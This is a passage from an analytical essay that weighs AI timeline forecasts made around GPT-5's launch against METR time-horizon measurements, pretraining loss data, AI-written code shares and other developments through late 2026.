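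Jack Clark of Anthropic said at the end of August that things were still "pretty well on track" for what the company calls powerful AI. Mowshowitz said he would be greatly surprised if it arrived on that schedule. Forecasts on Metaculus moved later during the year, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
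| Clark | Powerful AI | Possible to build by the end of 2026, with many copies running in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | AGI, on a typical definition | 2031 |
| Wildeford | AGI | Median of 2033, unchanged by GPT-5 |
| Metaculus | AGI | 2033, after 2030 early in the year |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 15% by the start of 2029, 45% by the start of 2033 |
| Marcus | AGI | 8 to 15 years away |

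The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. The essay that reports the Metaculus figures compares such delays to Elon Musk's repeated promises of self-driving cars, and suggests that forecasters who keep postponing should rethink from the beginning. That worry is reasonable, because a date that slips three years in less than one year is moving away faster than time passes. But forecasters are supposed to update on new evidence, and it would take several years of slips in the same direction to show bias.

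In August, before his argument with Krishnan, Mowshowitz called GPT-5 "strong evidence against very rapid scenarios" and weak evidence for slower progress in general. He wrote that GPT-5 might have been much more impressive and shown that existing techniques could reach AGI fairly soon, but this hadn't happened. In his September post, he says much less about this and endorses a comment that the launch was "not much of an update". The two positions are compatible, since someone who already thought very rapid scenarios unlikely would barely change their forecast by dropping them. But someone who read only the September post would miss how much he had conceded in August.

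Wildeford's model had predicted a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. A result that close to the prediction should make both a sudden acceleration and a stall somewhat less likely, and leave the middle of the forecast roughly unchanged.

Mowshowitz also appealed to the rule of conservation of expected evidence. If a brilliant GPT-5 would have made someone expect AGI sooner, an ordinary one must make them expect it later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance by some date and GPT-5 a 20% chance of being a huge leap, which would raise their AGI estimate to 45%. An ordinary GPT-5 must then lower it to 20%, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, have to average 25%. Someone who had been confident of a huge leap would have to lower their estimate much more.

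### How much evidence would "proven wrong" take?

Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, gave the most detailed account of a changed forecast. At the start of 2025, he put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August he lowered these to 15% and 45%. He took ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and moved half to the next four years and half to the time after that.

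He had thought it plausible that companies would make very fast gains in 2025 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning. That might have produced a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. He now expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for about the next two years.

Greenblatt's dates follow from several steps. AI first has to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. At that success rate, GPT-5 could manage tasks of only 25 minutes. A working month is about 167 hours, so the task length has to grow about 400-fold, which takes between eight and nine doublings. At 170 days each, those doublings would take four years, until the second half of 2029. Reaching month-long tasks by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance. He guessed that automating research engineering would take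 around two years after that milestone, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. At the 170-day pace, the steps add up to a date between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits his 45% estimate quite well.

Greenblatt put the chance that doublings would come twice as fast as he expected, before AI reached month-long tasks, at 10% to 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with shorter timelines, put it at about 35%. The usual argument for faster doublings is that someone who can handle a one-month project already has most of the skills for a two-month one. The software engineer Steve Newman doubts this in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*. With two months available, he might spend the first two weeks building prototypes or learning a new programming technique, which would make no sense in a shorter project. Nobody had data on this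 in 2025, because no model could do tasks anywhere near that long. One reader of Greenblatt's post on LessWrong was struck by how much everyone's forecasts relied on a single data set from METR.

By Bayes' rule, Greenblatt's revision from 25% to 15% for 2029 makes sense if the events of 2025 were about 1.9 times as likely in a world that misses the 2029 date as in a world that meets it. That factor is his old odds (0.333) divided by his new odds (0.176), where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, a year like 2025 might have had a 95% chance in the slower world and a 50% chance in the faster one. His change from 50% to 45% for 2033 needs a factor of only 1.2.

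Showing that a forecast was "effectively proven wrong" requires much stronger evidence. To cut the probability of reaching the milestone from 25% to 1%, the evidence must be 33 times as likely if the milestone is missed as if it is reached. Even if a year like 2025 were certain given a miss, it would need to have only about a 3% chance given success. That is hard to believe, because the time horizon kept doubling at least as fast as before during 2025.

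Greenblatt's factor of 1.9 also covers everything else he learned in 2025 up to August. When a reader asked whether he was making too much of a single model, he replied on Redwood Research's blog that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the launch had only prompted him to write it up. Even if half the evidence had come from GPT-5, its own factor would have been about 1.4, which would lower 25% to about 20%.

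A change of this size has limited consequences for policy. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt says decisions should be much the same whether the median is 15 years or 6. He thinks the chance of very short timelines matters more, and that a rise from 20% to 50% in the chance of full automation within three years should potentially change strategy substantially. His own change was smaller and in the other direction. It was a good reason to worry somewhat less about the next three years, but a 15% chance of automated AI research by 2029 is still far too high for a government to ignore.

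### If pretraining had hit a wall

Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, on three possible reasons why OpenAI had not scaled up GPT-5's pretraining. Pretraining may have hit a wall, or at least may now give much smaller gains than it used to. The next scale-up may be taking longer to get right. Or a bigger model may be possible but not worth the cost, because most users don't need one. Hobbhahn also asks whether AGI requires better pretrained models or whether enough reinforcement learning on existing ones would be sufficient.

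These give six combinations, and he thinks timelines would lengthen much in only one, where pretraining has hit a wall and AGI needs better pretrained models. He made a "tiny update" towards slower timelines, since reinforcement learning was already his main reason for expecting early AGI.

The bad combination is one of six, but its probability need not be one in six. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a wall and a 60% chance that AGI needs better pretrained models, and treats the two as independent, should give the bad combination 24%. Hobbhahn also doesn't mention that if AGI needs a better pretrained model and the next one is merely late, AGI will probably be late too.

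His analysis also leaves out what GPT-5 showed about reinforcement learning, which Wildeford considered the most important evidence. OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration of o3 suggested that reasoning models might improve extremely quickly throughout 2025. If they had, Wildeford argues, GPT-5 should have been a large leap, and it wasn't. GPT-5 therefore counted against the fastest forecasts, even for people who thought pretraining no longer mattered. Wildeford was still unsure whether pretraining was finished, and whether training on easily checked problems would help with writing, research and analysis.

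### Rapid progress, but towards AGI?

Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong commenter, agreed with Mowshowitz that AI was making rapid progress, but disagreed that this included progress towards AGI. After months of using o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, he was more certain than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He wrote that they were useful, but worse than he had expected at acting independently and understanding what they were doing.

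Ruthenis compared them to Cyc, a decades-long project to build AI by entering common-sense knowledge by hand. Cyc grew to 30 million statements, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The number of statements doubled about every six years, and on that trend it would reach 100 million, supposedly as much as a typical person knows, in 2032. Ruthenis sees no reason to think this exponential growth would have led to general intelligence. He suspects that companies won't get there by paying experts to write out examples of their reasoning for a model to learn from, either.

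The comparison identifies a real gap in Mowshowitz's argument. A rising time horizon on software tasks is evidence of progress towards AGI only if the other abilities AGI needs come with it, or if researchers find them separately. But language models had already done much that Cyc never did, including winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, and Nesov based his reply on that result. He argued that one could no longer rule out AGI from language models of roughly the current size. They clearly lacked continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills and knowledge after training. He thought that some form of post-training might supply it without a larger model, and that nobody knew how hard this would be because the field had only recently started to treat the lack of it as a major obstacle.

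Newman gives a reason to think models will find it hard to learn on the job. People learn from very few examples. A teenager can learn to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow. A model that learns this slowly could not pick up much from a single job. Newman drafted these points before the launch, and he says GPT-5 gave him no reason to change them.

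The evidence of 2025 gave more support to Nesov's claim that AGI can't be ruled out than to Mowshowitz's stronger claim of rapid progress towards it. Mowshowitz says forecasts should allow for new methods, since researchers don't keep repeating what has stopped working. That justifies expecting some discoveries, but past discoveries are a poor guide to when a particular one will come. The dispute matters less for policy, because Ruthenis also gave about a 20% chance to language models becoming a transformative or even deadly technology without being true AGI, and he agreed that governments should respond to that possibility in largely the same way.

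### The superforecasters' miss

Mowshowitz also criticized superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, whose AI timelines tend to be long. In a 2022 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an estimate to which Mowshowitz responded, "You are not serious people." Experts in the field gave it 8.6%.

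One such miss proves little, as he partly admits, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. The survey's other results, forecasts of how well AI would do on three benchmarks by June 2025, are better evidence.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
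| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' figures imply that the chance of all four outcomes happening was between about 1 in 32,000, if the outcomes were independent, and 2.3%, if they overlapped as much as possible. The chance lies somewhere between the two because the outcomes were far from independent, since faster progress in language models would make all of them more likely. It is fair to conclude that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, and that the experts did too, to a lesser degree. Mowshowitz quotes only questions on which AI did better than expected, so a proper test of bias would use every AI question in the survey.

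The superforecasters underestimated how soon AI would pass particular tests. That is a good reason to give their long AGI timelines less weight, but it cannot show that AGI is close. AI has most often beaten expectations on tests, and insiders have overestimated how soon it would be put to practical use. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September Mowshowitz put the real share at about 40%, and at 20% to 25% for code that went into actual products. A commenter called niplav objected that Amodei might have meant only Anthropic's own code. Mowshowitz thought the prediction was a good reason to trust Anthropic's forecasts less, especially about how quickly people would adopt AI.

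## What happened between September 2025 and December 2026

### Time horizons after GPT-5

The first new time horizon after Mowshowitz's September post gave the sceptics some support. On 19 November 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from the GPT-5 family. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. At that rate the horizon would double only about every 14 months. METR still called the result on trend, because it fell between the trend lines for doubling every seven months and every four months. GPT-5 was already above the slower line, so its successor could stay above it with very little improvement.

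Days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, more than twice GPT-5's figure. Someone judging AI progress by one launch that month could therefore have seen either a near-stall or a leap. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped heavily, at 75 to 350 minutes for OpenAI's model and 110 to 1,268 minutes for Anthropic's.

When METR expanded its set of tasks in January 2026, Opus 4.5's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold, with new time horizon estimates of 320 and 214 minutes. In August 2025, after lowering his expectations for fast progress, Greenblatt had forecast that the horizon would double about every 170 days. At that rate, it would have grown from GPT-5's 214 minutes to 334 by the time Opus 4.5 came out, so what had looked like a leap on the old tasks was very close to his forecast. But the longer trend became steeper,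 because the new tasks lowered METR's estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. This cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

The next result was harder to reconcile with a slow forecast. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecasts much too conservative. At Greenblatt's pace, the horizon would have grown from GPT-5's corrected figure of 203 minutes to about 7 hours in February, and would have reached 12 hours only in June. An eight-hour horizon, which according to Redwood Research he had once thought plausible for August 2025, arrived about six months late. But Opus 4.6's confidence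 interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement was also compatible with his slower pace.

Starting from GPT-5's original time horizon of 137 minutes, a doubling every 170 days would give about 17 hours by 6 December 2026, and a doubling every 210 days would give about 11. Starting from the corrected 203 minutes, the projections are about 25 and 17 hours. METR could not distinguish between these projections with its expanded set of tasks. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models could do all but a few of the tasks, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it estimated would take a person at least eight hours.

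This affects the horizons themselves more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis also could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

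Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the progress before GPT-5 look less impressive, but not the progress afterwards, because GPT-5 was already past that range.

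*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning problems, also finds that time horizons have grown, doubling about every five months since 2023. Its horizons are much longer than METR's, so only the growth rates are comparable.

| Model | Released | METR, original tasks | METR, expanded tasks | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min, later 3 h 23 min | 14.5 h |
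| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 h | 37.7 h |

On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, OpenAI's most expensive models gained 2.8 points in the four months from o3-pro to GPT-5 Pro and 8.3 points in the next five months, up to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. Epoch also built MirrorCode, a test in which a model has to recreate an existing program. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which Epoch believed would take a human engineer weeks. That is one success on a task with a clear specification, but no model was close to it when Krishnan declared that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproved.

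### Pretraining starts to improve again

Epoch had expected larger pretraining runs to become worthwhile again. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which includes figures on pretraining before and after GPT-5. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict.

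The measure is called loss. At each point in a text, a pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. If p is always one half, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always one quarter, it is 1.39. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, so these two cases have perplexities of 2 and 4. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if four tokens were equally likely to come next.

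OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' loss on this code, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

The slow years confirm much of what Newport and Marcus had said. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, a shift Newport had described correctly.

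But the same figures count against the conclusion he drew from it. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Much of that gain came from applying reinforcement learning to the same underlying model.

GPT-4.5's loss was well below GPT-4's and about the same as that of the much later GPT-5.5. A bigger run had therefore produced a better predictor, as the scaling laws predicted, even though users found the product disappointing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's data as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau. That is right for 2026, but it is fair to say that the models OpenAI sold had plateaued for most of the previous three years.

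A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that the improvement resumed because OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026 and then used its accumulated research and computing power in a series of larger runs. If so, this supports Hobbhahn's suggestion that the next scale-up was taking longer to get right, and part of the acceleration is catching up that OpenAI cannot repeat.

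This account fits Epoch's forecast of larger runs, but falling loss cannot confirm it, because better data and better methods also lower loss. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given level of performance 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Their models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI.

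The loss figures have other weaknesses. OpenAI admits that its test sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch could hide some progress. The change came far too early to explain the break in 2026.

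Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point and publishes Anthropic's own falling loss curve. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 report started the confidence in scaling, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He still considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends.

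Although loss has been falling seven times faster, model capabilities have not sped up by the same factor. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows the same break in trend. METR researchers hypothesize that the mismatch might arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For the argument about GPT-5, it matters most that loss and capability can diverge in both directions. Capability rose from 2023 to 2025 while loss hardly moved, and in 2026 loss improved much more sharply than the indexes.

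### A famous proof and ordinary work

On 20 November 2026, 15 months after commentators had asked whether AI progress was over, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month, and said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

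AI progress that includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't sensibly be called stalled. The proof is still compatible with Marcus's own definition of a wall, which is real progress in some areas and none in others, because mathematics with a proof checker is ideal for reinforcement learning. In October he had questioned whether AI's mathematical success would generalise. The proof is some evidence against his idea that models mostly fail outside their training data, since that data could not have included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But a system that can test every step may succeed at unfamiliar mathematics and still do badly at unfamiliar work that lacks such a test.

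Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, long-standing critics of the AI industry, had been more dismissive of that summer's results. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), they argued that the mathematics was less novel than it seemed and that the reported hacking feats mostly exposed poor security. Their advice to examine what a result adds is good, but November's proof can't plausibly be criticized for lack of novelty.

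The sceptics had better evidence from office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its Capabilities Index. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but judgement lagged behind. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

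Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by the chart were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The implied horizons are estimates from Epoch's index, at lengths that METR's earlier tasks could not measure reliably, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than forecast from June to October 2026. This matters more than the size of the gap, because if real work were only harder by a constant factor, AI would reach each level later but progress at the same pace. Four months is a short period, but if the slower growth continued, it would be a serious objection to timelines based on METR's tasks.

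There is some evidence of improvement outside the benchmarks. In 2025, METR found that an agent's code very rarely passed human review even when it passed the automatic tests. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that software maintainers would accept roughly half of the test-passing repairs by recent agents on SWE-bench Verified. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Because maintainers would still reject about half of the repairs, someone has to review them all.

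That is compatible with the complaints about reliability and cost in Marcus's November 2026 post "The great Generative AI unraveling". On cost, one worry is that newer models score better only because they use far more computation on each task. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget at the time, but performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* reaches a similar conclusion about recent progress generally. Neither shows that AI companies will earn back what they have spent, which depends on prices and customers as well as on the models.

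### Code written by AI

Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code, which Mowshowitz had marked as a failure, looked better a year later. According to Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. If the forecast is read as covering only Anthropic's code, as niplav had suggested, it came true within about a year of its deadline. The filing does not show that it came true for code in general. Amodei was wrong about the date, but it was a larger mistake to conclude from the missed deadline that AI would not reach 90%.

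The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research, because people may ask for much more code once it takes less effort to produce. In July 2026, Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant individual researchers were plausibly a little more than twice as productive.

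METR then examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

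One alternative explanation doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research. In a reply to the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's progress showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If so, each company's progress sped up once and then stayed steady. That would be far from a stall, but also much less alarming than AI that keeps accelerating its own development.

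Epoch AI likewise linked the earlier acceleration, which appeared in three of its four measures, to reasoning models. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, where models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not used reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions. If that is the reason, progress is fastest where companies direct their training, as Newport had argued in 2025.

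### Timelines at the end of 2026

Mowshowitz's view changed a great deal in the 14 months after he named 2031 for AGI. In November 2026, he wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, possibly less than a year away, though the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. Self-improvement is a different milestone from AGI, but it is hard to expect it in 2027 and still treat 2031 as the natural guess for AGI. If anything, his 2025 defence of rapid progress was too cautious by his later standards.

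In February 2026 Kwa, also at METR, published a simple model with a longer timeline. It predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032, close to the dates Greenblatt had given in August 2025. Altman, by contrast, said in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes this, but the remark is too vague to score as a forecast.

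The White House also adopted grander language. In September 2026, a year after Krishnan had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, it signed a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence with leading AI companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the title doesn't show when officials expected AGI.

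Clark had expected that it would be possible to build powerful AI by the end of 2026, a deadline that is now close. Anthropic uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that matches Nobel Prize winners across most fields and can work independently on long tasks. In early December, Claude had a result in mathematics that easily meets the Nobel standard for that one field. But the best public models still fell short of an ordinary employee in Epoch's tests, and METR's staff could not use the evaluations that models designed. Clark's claim was about what companies could build, and they have stronger models that they have not released. On the public evidence, though, he was too early, and Mowshowitz was right to doubt the schedule.
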